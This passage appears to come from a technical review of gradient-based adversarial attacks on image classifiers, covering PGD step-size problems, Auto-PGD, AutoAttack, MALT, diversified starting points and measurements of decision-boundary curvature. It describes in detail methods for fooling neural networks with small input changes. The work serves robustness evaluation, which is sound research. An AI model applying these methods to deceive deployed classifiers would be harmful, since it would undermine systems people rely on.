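Carlini and Wagner's results with different optimisers support this. They ran their attack with plain gradient descent, with momentum, and with Adam, which adapts the step size for each coordinate. All three found equally good adversarial examples, though Adam was considerably faster. Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had kinks from both ReLUs and max pooling, which keeps the largest of four neighbouring values. If these kinks had regularly stalled plain descent, the other two methods should have found closer examples.

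Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, measured the effect of ReLU kinks on a one-step attack. They left the network as it was, but when computing gradients they replaced the ReLU's derivative, which jumps from 0 to 1, with the smooth curve

1 / (1 + e^(−10v)).

Using the smooth gradient doesn't change the decision boundary, so any extra errors come from a better attack. On ImageNet, with changes of at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, the smooth gradient lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 16.9% to 12.9% and an adversarially trained one's from 48.7% to 48.0%. This attack takes only one step, so it can't oscillate, and the results show only that the kinks make the gradient at one point slightly less representative of the gradient at nearby points.

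Training on examples from the smoother attack raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 34.5%. Training with two ordinary attack steps raised it by 0.6 points, so extra steps can partly make up for the kinks.

PGD can oscillate even where there is no kink, so a reversing gradient does not prove that there is one. PGD's signed steps always have full length, so if it minimises x² from 0.05 with steps of 0.1, it alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) states more generally that PGD's rule for step sizes can prevent convergence even on convex problems.

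Durgule measured the cosine between successive gradients at the first PGD step on two adversarially trained networks. It averaged 0.758 on the first and 0.198 on the second. At ε = 0.2, the first network kept only 8% robust accuracy and the second kept 68%, but steadier gradients do not necessarily mean a weaker network. Both average cosines are positive, so the attack typically did not begin by reversing direction. On the second network the standard deviation was 0.300, so about a quarter of images would have a negative cosine if the values were normally distributed.

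### Smaller steps, momentum and smoothing

An attack can wait to shrink its steps until they stop helping. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced one such attack, Auto-PGD, as part of AutoAttack. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

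It also uses momentum, adding a quarter of the previous move to three quarters of the new one. Moves in a constant direction keep their full size, while moves that alternate in direction shrink to 0.75/1.25 = 60% of their size. In the two-variable example, x₂ would still bounce, but between 0.06 and −0.06 instead of 0.1 and −0.1.

On 43 defended networks, average robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. With two other losses, Auto-PGD lowered it by a further 1.0 and 1.9 points compared with fixed-step PGD. A fixed step size therefore weakened PGD only slightly on average, at least when the evaluator had picked a good one. Auto-PGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on networks with gradient masking, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best.

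Other attacks adjust the step for each pixel separately. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* shrinks each pixel's step as its past gradients accumulate, as the optimiser AdaGrad does. In the two-variable example, the gradient for x₂ always has size 2, so after 100 steps the moves in x₂ would be a tenth of their initial length. *WITCHcraft* (2019) instead draws a random step size for every pixel at every step, which makes the attack less likely to alternate between the same two points.

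An attack can smooth the function instead of changing the step, by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients. For a function with kinks, this average is the gradient of a blurred version of the function. If the noise in the two-variable example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the step size, x₂ goes from 0.3 to 0.10, −0.04, 0.02 and −0.01, and the oscillation dies out. Noise much narrower than the step would leave the oscillation almost unchanged.

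This remedy also works on functions that jump. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replaced the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. They said this was meant to make gradients useless to an attacker. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that PGD with 400 steps did not reliably raise the loss on such a network and seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. The margin jumped repeatedly along a random direction, even for changes of less than 0.1% of the input.

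The successful attack averaged gradients at 20,000 random points around the current image before each of its 100 steps, or two million gradients per image. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, it reduced accuracy from the published 13.1% to 0% for the normally trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The new activation function therefore made adversarial training less effective than it is with ordinary ReLUs.

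## What measurements of real decision boundaries show

Xiao and colleagues claimed that a decision boundary can be "very unsmooth", and illustrated this with a drawing rather than a measurement. Other researchers have measured how far real boundaries lie from an image and how sharply they bend. They found that the boundaries mostly bend gently near ordinary images. This is evidence against a jagged surface, but it doesn't establish whether following the gradient leads to the nearest point on the boundary.

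### Measuring a bend

Let z be a point where the true class ties with a rival, and let G be the rival's logit minus the true class's. G is negative on the input's side of the boundary and positive beyond it. Its gradient at z is perpendicular to the boundary and points away from the input's side. Now take a short step of length t along the boundary's tangent plane, in the direction of a unit vector v. This changes G by about ½t²vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of G. The boundary has therefore bent back towards the input's side by

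½κ(v)t², where κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇G‖.

κ(v) is the boundary's curvature in direction v. It is positive where the boundary begins to curve around the input and negative where the misclassified region bulges towards the input. A sphere of radius r centred on the input has curvature 1/r in every direction. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) uses the same sign convention.

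An image with n values has n − 1 perpendicular directions along the boundary. To summarise the bending, one finds the direction with the largest curvature, then the largest among the directions perpendicular to it, and so on. These are the principal curvatures, 3,071 of them for a CIFAR-10 image. They are eigenvalues of the shape operator,

S = PHP / ‖∇G‖, with P = I − uuᵀ,

where u is the gradient scaled to length 1 and P removes whatever part of a vector points along it.

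In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) argue that this older formula gives wrong answers, and derive a replacement. They tested both on nine spheres, whose principal curvatures are all 1/r. The older formula's average error was 1/(nr) on every sphere, which is exactly the error expected if n − 1 eigenvalues of the n-by-n matrix are the correct curvatures and the other is a zero for the direction of u. So the formula works once one discards the zero. But a version that doesn't scale u to length 1 is wrong, with an average error of about 150,000 on a sphere whose curvature is 0.1.

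For ReLU networks, where H is zero or undefined everywhere, one can compare gradients a finite distance h apart,

Hv ≈ ( ∇G(z + hv) − ∇G(z) ) / h,

which picks up the kinks lying within h, so the answer depends on h. Or one can train a network with a smooth activation function, and then the measurement is exact but concerns a different network.

### Flat along most directions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (*Classification regions of deep neural networks*, 2017) measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, at points near 1,000 validation images. The large majority of the curvatures were close to zero. Among the rest, negative curvature outweighed positive, which suggests that the wrong class's region tends to bulge towards the image. However, the paper's signs are inconsistent. The average curvature near natural images is negative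 in the text but positive for 97% of LeNet's natural images in a table. The paper's formula and its detection algorithm also subtract the two logits in opposite orders. A boundary that bulges towards the image is the simplest way to reconcile the table with the algorithm.

Attacks travel largely in the few directions in which the boundary curves most. Fawzi and colleagues collected these directions from the boundary near 100 training images and found that the boundary near unseen images also curves along them. The first 200 of these shared directions make up 6.5% of the input's dimensions. A random perturbation has 25% of its length in that subspace, as expected from √0.065, but an adversarial perturbation has 64% on LeNet and 60% on NiN.

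The same researchers also tested whether the region for a single class contains isolated pockets, using CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. For 1,000 pairs of points with the same predicted class, their program tried to join the two points by a chain of straight segments that stayed within the class. It always succeeded, even when one point was an adversarial example or perturbed noise. A straight line between two ordinary images stayed within the class about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more images usually fell outside it. The regions therefore seem connected but not convex. A connected region can still come close to an image in two separate places, as the two arms of a horseshoe do.

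He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured distances instead. From each image they moved outwards in random perpendicular directions until the class changed, using 784 directions on MNIST, each taken both ways, and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Their steps were coarse, with L2 lengths of 0.56 on MNIST and 0.43 on CIFAR-10. C&W found adversarial examples for the ordinary networks at average L2 distances of 2.0 and 0.18 respectively. On CIFAR-10 the first step was more than twice that average distance, so these measurements describe an image's wider surroundings. Paiton and colleagues add that clipping pixel values to the valid range changed the directions, and in their check on 100 MNIST images, no pair was still perpendicular.

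He and colleagues found that adversarial training brought the boundary closer in random directions on MNIST and pushed it away on CIFAR-10. Yet the average distance to the adversarial examples found by C&W rose on both datasets, by 20% on MNIST and 4.6-fold on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the typical distance to the boundary fell while the shortest known distance rose, which is a good reason not to infer one from the other.

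The same paper also tested a defence that classifies 100 random points in a cube around the input and takes a majority vote. Applied to C&W's adversarial examples, the defence recovered the true class for 95% of them on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. If the boundary were flat, about half of the random points around an example just beyond it would fall on each side, and the vote would be close to a coin toss. Where the vote recovered the true class, most of the points must have been in that class, which at first looks like evidence that the adversarial examples lie near the tips of spikes.

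The bulge need not be sharp, though. A random step of length t moves only about t/√n along the perpendicular to the boundary, while a bulge with average curvature −k recedes by ½kt². The second exceeds the first once

k > 2 / (t√n).

On MNIST the cube extends 0.3 in each pixel, so a typical t is 4.85, and a k of only 0.015 is enough for about 84% of random neighbours to fall back into the true class. A sphere with that curvature has a radius of 68, whereas the distance from the digit to the boundary is 2. In 784 dimensions, random sampling can therefore make a boundary look like a spike even though it bends very little in any one direction.

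### Fifty perpendicular directions

The most thorough measurements come from Paiton and colleagues at the University of Tübingen, who published theirs in November 2026. They used two CIFAR-10 architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, and trained each once normally and once adversarially. For 100 test images, ten per class, they first searched for the nearest boundary point. They then looked for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, then perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50 directions. Each search minimised

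1/L(x + δ, y) + c‖δ‖

subject to misclassification, valid pixel values and the right angles, with a binary search for the constant c. The method is greedy, since it never revises an earlier direction.

These directions are the axes of a subspace. In the subspace spanned by the first m axes, the researchers drew 100 random directions and located the boundary along each by bisection. They could then see whether the boundary stays close in directions between the axes or is farther away.

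Their appendix gives accuracies at several distances along each of the first ten axes, and from these one can recover the number of images whose boundary lies within reach. For the ResNet-50 pair the counts out of 100 are:

| Training | L2 distance | 1st direction | 2nd direction | 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 89 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
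| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 60 | 40 | 19 |
| Adversarial | 2.0 | 97 | 94 | 81 |

On the ordinary network, 89 of the 100 images have a boundary within 0.25 even in the tenth direction. A single flat boundary cannot produce this, because a ray at 90° to its perpendicular runs parallel to it and never reaches it. Either the boundary curves around the image, or the later directions reach other parts of it, perhaps bordering other classes.

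Between the axes, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as dimensions were added, with most of the growth in the first few. In less frequent cases, the boundary lay much farther out between two axes than on either. If each of 50 axes met its own flat wall at distance D, as in a box, a line in a random direction would run about 2.8D before hitting a wall, compared with D if the boundary were a sphere. Paiton and colleagues describe the boundary as only marginally farther away across the subspace than at its closest point, which is closer to the sphere than to the box.

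Two features of the procedure tend to make the boundary look smooth. First, the researchers kept only boundary points with valid pixel values, which left as few as 40% of the sampled directions on the ordinary network and 60% on the adversarially trained one. Longer rays are more likely to leave the valid range, so this filter may have removed some of the farthest points. Second, bisection finds one crossing on each ray, but not necessarily the first, so it could miss a thin slab of misclassified inputs like the one that FGSM jumps across.

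They measured curvature on 50 of the images. The main text mentions 50 boundary points, but an appendix describes ten directions per image. Every point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, and on the ordinary network the average tended to be negative, as Fawzi and colleagues had found nine years earlier. Curvature was more extreme within the subspaces of close directions than within random subspaces. It was also greater near adversarial examples than on the boundary between two test images.

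The results were similar for WideResNet-70, although the curvature measurements covered only ten images, with eight directions per image. The same trends appeared on MNIST but were harder to measure. The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digits, and on the ordinary network about 90% of the rays in a six-dimensional subspace met the boundary outside the valid pixel range.

### What adversarial training does to the shape

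In the Tübingen measurements, adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it, especially near them. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) had earlier reported similar flattening, measured differently, in a trained ResNet-18 after 20 more epochs of training on adversarial examples from DeepFool. The curvature of the loss around test images fell strongly, and cross-sections of the boundary became flatter. CIFAR-10 accuracies under different attacks, with pixel changes of at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, show how this affects an attacker.

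| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

On the ordinary network, the single-step attack FGSM misses adversarial examples for nearly 38% of test images. After fine-tuning, the gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD is four percentage points. The fine-tuned network is harder to fool, but FGSM now measures its robustness almost as well as PGD, which takes more computation.

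Curvature also affects the distance itself. Suppose the loss must rise by a for the class to change, has a gradient of length g at the image, and bends upwards with a curvature of at most ν. If the loss is quadratic, the boundary is no closer than

(g/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νa/g²) − 1 ).

With g = a = 1, this limit is 1 when ν is close to zero and 0.5 when ν is 4. Flattening the loss can therefore push the boundary away, provided the gradient does not grow. To test whether flatness causes robustness or is a by-product, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks without adversarial examples and penalised changes in the gradient near each image. At a perturbation limit of 8, their ResNet-18 kept 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training. Flatness appears to account for much, but not all, of the benefit of adversarial training.

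Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, ran DeepFool on 1,000 ImageNet images. DeepFool treats the network as linear in each round, so needing fewer rounds is a rough sign that the network is more linear. DeepFool needed a median of four rounds (at most 15) on an ordinary ResNet-50 and a median of two (at most four) on an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's adversarial examples were 17 times as far from the original images (3.618 against 0.209).

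Decision-based attacks with a limited number of queries measured a smaller ratio between the two networks' distances, so they overstated the distance by a larger factor on the ordinary network, where the boundary bends more. Marro and Lombardi, by contrast, used a pool of mostly gradient-based attacks and found a larger error after adversarial training.

A change in the neighbouring classes might help to explain that. Paiton and colleagues counted which wrong classes the 50 directions lead to, and found that adversarial training made the mix more varied for eight of CIFAR-10's ten classes on ResNet-50 and for six on WideResNet-70. When more wrong classes lie at similar distances, an attack has more chances to move toward one that isn't the nearest, as happened in the three-class example even though the boundary was perfectly flat. Adversarial training may therefore remove errors caused by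 curvature while adding errors caused by competing classes, though nobody has tested this directly. Some kinds of adversarial training also don't flatten the surface, and one-step training can make the loss curve more sharply.

### Smooth boundaries with several nearest points

Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the older ideas that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets and that they come from sharp protrusions of the boundary. This seems right for the networks they measured, because a pocket or sharp protrusion would not leave the boundary close in dozens of perpendicular directions and in most of the space between them. The measurements are also evidence against a "very unsmooth" boundary, if that means one that is jagged at the scale of the distance from an input to the boundary.

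They say much less about local minima. Consider a boundary point at distance d where the line from the input meets the boundary at a right angle. A small sideways step of length t along the boundary changes the squared distance by about

t² · (1 − dκ).

Suppose a boundary point lies at distance d from the input, the line between them is perpendicular to the boundary, and curvature toward the input counts as positive. The point is a local minimum of distance if every principal curvature is below 1/d, and is not a local minimum if any principal curvature exceeds 1/d. Paiton and colleagues mention the same limit for the closest boundary points. An attack that has converged to a local minimum has therefore stopped where the boundary curves around the input no more tightly than a sphere of radius d. This is true however many local minima there are, so curvature measured at these points cannot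 be used to determine their number.

The informative places to measure curvature are between the boundary points that are locally nearest to the input. If a smooth, connected stretch of boundary has two separate points of this kind, it must also have a third point where the distance to the input is stationary but not a local minimum. The curvature there is at least 1/d, where d is that third point's distance from the input. This doesn't require a sharp bend, since a curvature of 0.5 is enough at a distance of 2. If the two minima lie on separate stretches, such as two parallel planes, the boundary doesn't need to curve.

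The Tübingen data could help to distinguish these cases. Suppose the boundary is 0.1 away in the first direction and 0.2 away in a perpendicular one. A single circular arc through both points, with the first as its nearest, must have a radius of 0.25, or a curvature of 4. If the curvature measured in that plane is far lower, the second direction has probably met another stretch of boundary, which may have a local minimum of its own. Paiton and colleagues do not make this comparison. They also do not remove the right-angle constraint from the later end points to see whether each moves back to the first, so their results do not establish that the 50 directions correspond to 50 local minima.

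A more basic limitation is that the search uses gradients. If a basin of attraction is so small that the optimiser never enters it, the adversarial examples in it do not appear in any of the plots. Later searches do explore new directions, because each must be at right angles to the earlier ones. On average each later direction was longer than the one before, so there is no sign that the first was badly wrong. But this check would miss a closer point 40° away from the first direction. On Carlini and colleagues' small network, a verifier found points that C&W had missed by 30% or more, but no verifier can find exact minimum distances on a ResNet-50.

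The study also doesn't cover kinks. The networks in its curvature measurements used ELU, an activation function whose slope changes continuously, and the researchers leave ReLU networks to future work. Fawzi and colleagues' older result came from more conventional networks but is less precise.

### Random networks, where one step is enough

For networks with random weights, mathematicians can prove how smooth the surroundings of an input are. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study

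f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ · x),

with k hidden units, an activation function ψ, random weight vectors wᵢ of length about 1 and random signs aᵢ. The sign of f is the predicted class. Let the input have n values and length √n. With high probability f(x) is then of order 1, and so is the length of its gradient, so a linear function with these values would change sign at a distance of order 1. The second derivatives are at most of order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. The gradient therefore hardly changes over any distance much shorter than √n, which is 55 for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image. One step along it crosses the boundary.

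Near-linearity also means that the step points almost directly at the nearest boundary point. If the gradient changes by at most a fraction ρ of its length within the relevant ball, no boundary point is closer than |f|/(‖∇f‖(1 + ρ)), and moving straight in the step's direction reaches one within |f|/(‖∇f‖(1 − ρ)). The distance found this way is therefore at most (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the true minimum, which is an overestimate of at most 22% for ρ = 0.1, and ρ shrinks as n grows.

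The theorem also covers ReLU networks, although they have no useful second derivatives. For these networks, the proof bounds how many units can switch on or off. When n = 3,072, a move of length 1 switches at most about 7% of the units on average. Because the switched units have random weights, their contributions to the gradient mostly cancel. In experiments with ReLU networks of one hidden layer, a single gradient step changed the sign of every output once n and k were above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but had to be larger.

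*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, by Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, extends the proof to any fixed number of layers, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a wider range of activation functions. The required widths grow quickly with the number of layers, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the calculation that curvature can grow exponentially with depth. If the depth increases fast enough with n, the output becomes nearly constant and adversarial examples disappear.

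Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves this near-linearity, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. The proofs need independent weights, but training makes weights depend on the data and on one another. The shared directions that Fawzi and colleagues found suggest that training bends the boundaries along particular patterns. The ordinary ResNet-18 is more direct evidence, since a single step failed on 38% of its test images, while 20 steps failed on almost none.

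The proofs also don't cover the trap in the three-class example, because these random networks, like the one in Deng and colleagues' theorem, have only one output.

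## Choosing where to aim before the walk begins

If the starting point largely determines where a gradient walk ends, an attack that chooses its start or its target well should find closer adversarial examples than one that starts at random. BOSH chose new starts based on how earlier walks had ended. Several other attacks choose a start or target before the first step, using the logits and gradients at the image, or a second image that the model already assigns to another class. Experiments with these attacks test the idea on networks far too large for exact verification.

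### Aiming at the nearest class

In the three-class example, an attack with a fixed target avoids the trap. Moving left from 0 raises the margin at first, because class A falls further behind, but the true class's lead over B shrinks steadily from 4.8 to 0. An attack that lowers only this lead can therefore reach the boundary with B without passing through a region where the lead grows.

It still has to pick the right class. For each wrong class i, the L2 distance to its boundary is roughly

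dᵢ = (Z_y − Zᵢ) / ‖∇(Z_y − Zᵢ)‖₂,

the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the gap's gradient. In the example this gives 3/3 = 1.0 for A and 4.8/8 = 0.6 for B. Ranking the classes by logit would put A first, and an attack with a radius of 0.8 and time for only one target would fail. With ten classes the order hardly matters, since the attack can try all nine wrong ones. On ImageNet, 100 steps towards each of 999 classes would take 99,900 steps per image, so attacks try only a few.

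Even aiming at classes in order of their logits helps. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, compared two versions of 20-step PGD. One reduced the correct class's lead over whichever class was currently the runner-up. The other reduced its lead over one chosen class at a time and kept the best result. The second version raised the attack's success rate from 49.1% to 51.4% on CIFAR-10, and by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points on three other datasets.

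Some of that gain could come simply from running PGD several times per image. Croce and Hein made a fairer comparison by running Auto-PGD either with five random restarts and no target, or once towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs gave the lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 networks. Random restarts usually add so little that the four extra runs would hardly explain this result. On MNIST, however, the random restarts did better for six of nine networks.

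### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack includes these targeted runs. It applies four attacks in a fixed order, each only to the images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified.

1. Auto-PGD follows the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps, without a target.
2. Auto-PGD takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine classes. At every step it treats the boundary with the target class as flat and moves towards it.
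4. Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses no gradient.

The aimed Auto-PGD runs lower a ratio of logits,

(Z_y − Z_t) / ( Z₍₁₎ − ½(Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎) ),

where t is the target and Z₍₁₎, Z₍₂₎ and so on are the logits from largest to smallest. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, whereas it moves the dividing point between the basins under cross-entropy. That alone doesn't remove the trap. The untargeted version of the ratio puts the runner-up in place of Z_t and divides by Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎. In the three-class example it equals 3(1 − x)/(8(0.6 + x)) near the input, which falls to the right, towards the farther boundary.

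*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses only the model's scores, so a misleading gradient can't affect it. The L∞ version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour channel of a stripe by the full ε. It then picks a random square, changes each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε from its original value, and keeps the change if the margin falls. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Each square can move many pixels across a flat region at once.

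It can still fall into the three-class trap because it also accepts only changes that lower the margin. Starting near x = 0, it would reach B's side only if a single square moved x to −0.225 or beyond, where the lead over B is back down to 3.

Croce and Hein ran all four AutoAttack attacks on 49 networks from published defences. The networks' robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. The few defences described next, all for CIFAR-10 except the last, show what caused the reductions.

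| Defence | Cross-entropy, one start | Logit ratio, five random starts | Logit ratio, nine target classes | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 61.74% | 60.64% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
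| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 44.50% | 41.16% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 31.27% | 32.34% | 18.50% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues), MNIST | 90.57% | 89.75% | 90.57% | 88.50% |

On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the three additions to a single cross-entropy run lowered accuracy by only another 0.7 points. But the choice of target class matters a great deal on the networks trained with feature scattering and adversarial interpolation. Five random starts left their accuracy nearly 12 points higher than nine runs that were each aimed at a chosen class, with the same family of loss and the same number of steps per run.

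For neural level sets, changing the loss accounted for most of the difference. The network's logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero for almost every pixel, as happened with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein found that dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD work much better. In the last two rows, Square Attack lowered accuracy the most. On its own, it reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.56%.

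Melis, Scionis and colleagues (*Less is more?*, 2025) ran attacks in sequence on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured what each one added. The table gives the share of images that survived under the L∞ norm, with ε = 8/255 and no random starts.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | plus nine targets | plus FAB | plus Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarially trained | 71.4% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
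| PreActResNet-18, adversarially trained | 61.2% | 58.6% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained transformer | 59.7% | 58.2% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| ResNet-18 with k-winners-take-all | 35.7% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 13.5% |

On the three adversarially trained networks, aiming at particular classes removed between 1.5 and 3.6 points, and the two attacks that followed removed at most 0.1. Random starts usually changed the final figure by 0.1 points or less, and sometimes raised it. This is what one would expect if competing classes caused most of the remaining traps on such networks, though the aimed runs also used a different loss and nine times as many steps.

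### MALT

AutoAttack targets the classes with the highest logits, but the three-class example shows that this ranking can miss the nearest class. Melamed and colleagues rank targets by the distance estimate instead. Their attack, MALT (mesoscopic almost linearity targeting), computes the estimate for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits. It then runs Auto-PGD towards the nine classes with the smallest estimates, stopping as soon as one run succeeds. "Mesoscopic" refers to distances like the one between an image and its closest adversarial example, over which the researchers expect a network to be almost linear.

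The tests covered four adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255, with 10,000 images each, and five for ImageNet at ε = 4/255, with 5,000 images each. MALT succeeded on every image on which AutoAttack did, and on 12 more across the CIFAR-100 tests and 10 more across the ImageNet tests. The largest reduction in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was from 36.88% to 36.81%, on a WideResNet-70-16, and one network showed none. On ImageNet the reductions ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points, with a Swin-L transformer going from 59.90% to 59.84%.

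In two of the ImageNet examples, the classes that MALT reached ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, so AutoAttack had never targeted them. Such images are rare, however. Widening the candidate list from 100 classes to all 999 wrong ones left Swin-L's accuracy unchanged at 59.84%.

MALT was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100, more because it leaves out FAB and Square Attack than because of the ranking. For an image that survives every attack, AutoAttack makes 9,727 forward and backward passes through the network and MALT makes 1,900. AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks account for only 2,000 of its passes, so nearly all of the saving comes from leaving out the other two. FAB and Square Attack also added almost nothing on the adversarially trained networks that Melis and colleagues tested.

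The distance estimate doesn't quite match these tests. It is exact for a linear model under the L2 norm, but the tests limited the L∞ norm, which requires dividing the gap by the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. Suppose an image has four pixels. The gap to class C is 1, with gradient (1, 0, 0, 0), and the gap to class D is 1.2, with gradient (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). C is closer under L2, at 1.0 versus 1.2, but D is closer under L∞, at 0.6 versus 1.0. The two rankings agree when the gradients for all classes are spread over the pixels to a similar degree, which may be why the L2 version works as well as it does.

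The ranking is also right only if the network is nearly linear. Melamed and colleagues measured how much the gradient changes on the way from an image to the edge of the L∞ ball. It hardly changed in random directions but changed more along the gradient. That larger change was about the same for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although an ImageNet image has almost 50 times as many values. On one image that AutoAttack failed to attack, the logits followed a visibly less straight path. If that is typical, the estimate is least accurate on the images where a better ranking would help most.

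Some trained networks are also provably near-linear, although the theorems about random weights do not cover them. The proof applies to a network with two layers, a smooth activation function and a single output, whose training data all lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Training changes only the first layer, and every update to a unit's weights is a combination of training inputs. The part of the weights perpendicular to the data therefore keeps its random initial values, and in those directions the gradient stays almost constant, much as it does in a fully random network. Because the network has only one output, the theorem doesn't show whether a ranking of several classes survives training.

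### Starts that spread the logits

An attack can also keep the same loss and choose better starting points. In Tashiro and colleagues' output-diversified initialization, the attack draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and takes two steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits. PGD or C&W then starts from the resulting point.

In the three-class example, the weighted sum is linear in x, and a set of weights is exactly as likely as the same set with all its signs reversed, so the sum increases to the left half the time. If the two steps together move x by more than 0.164, half of all starts land in B's basin, in any number of dimensions. At least one of five starts then succeeds with 97% probability, while uniform starts in a 784-dimensional L2 ball would need about 290 million attempts under the margin loss.

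The gain is smaller on real networks. Tashiro and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained networks, with 20 starts for PGD and 10 for C&W. They shortened the diversified PGD runs by two steps to make the computation equal.

| Network | PGD, uniform starts | PGD, diversified starts | C&W, random starts, mean L2 | C&W, diversified starts, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% | 2.27 | 2.25 |
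| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% | 1.58 | 1.32 |

The largest effect was for C&W on ImageNet, where ten random starts overstated the average distance by at least 20%. Only the starts changed, so this is good evidence that the walks from random starts ended at worse local optima. On MNIST the overstatement was about 1%. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that diversified starts help more on more nonlinear networks. That may be true, but the three-class example is linear and benefits more than any of these networks, so the number and position of the competing classes could matter too.

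A good starting point can greatly reduce the computation an attack needs. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, a tuned PGD attack with random starts lowered accuracy to 44.51% after 180,000 steps per image. Diversified starts lowered it to 44.45% with 400 steps and 44.00% with 3,000. MultiTargeted, the attack by Gowal and colleagues that aims at each class in turn, reached 44.03% with 180,000 steps, and AutoAttack reached 44.04%. Because these methods choose their starts and targets differently, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between 400 runs of one attack, though all of them rely mainly on gradients.

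### Following the boundary inwards

In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), Brendel, Rauber and colleagues start their attack much farther from the original image, at the closest image in the dataset that the model assigns to a different class. The attack locates the boundary with up to ten bisection steps between the two images, then follows it towards the original image.

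At each step the attack computes the gradient b of the margin, which is perpendicular to the boundary, and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖x − x̃ − δ‖ subject to b · δ = c, ‖δ‖₂² ≤ r, and valid pixel values.

Here x is the original image, x̃ the current point and δ the next step. The first condition keeps the walk on the boundary if the boundary is locally flat, with c correcting for any drift. The second limits the step to a region where that assumption is reasonable. The attack needs no penalty constant like C&W's and no fixed ball like PGD's. It also works near the boundary, where gradients are more likely to be informative than at an image the model classifies very confidently.

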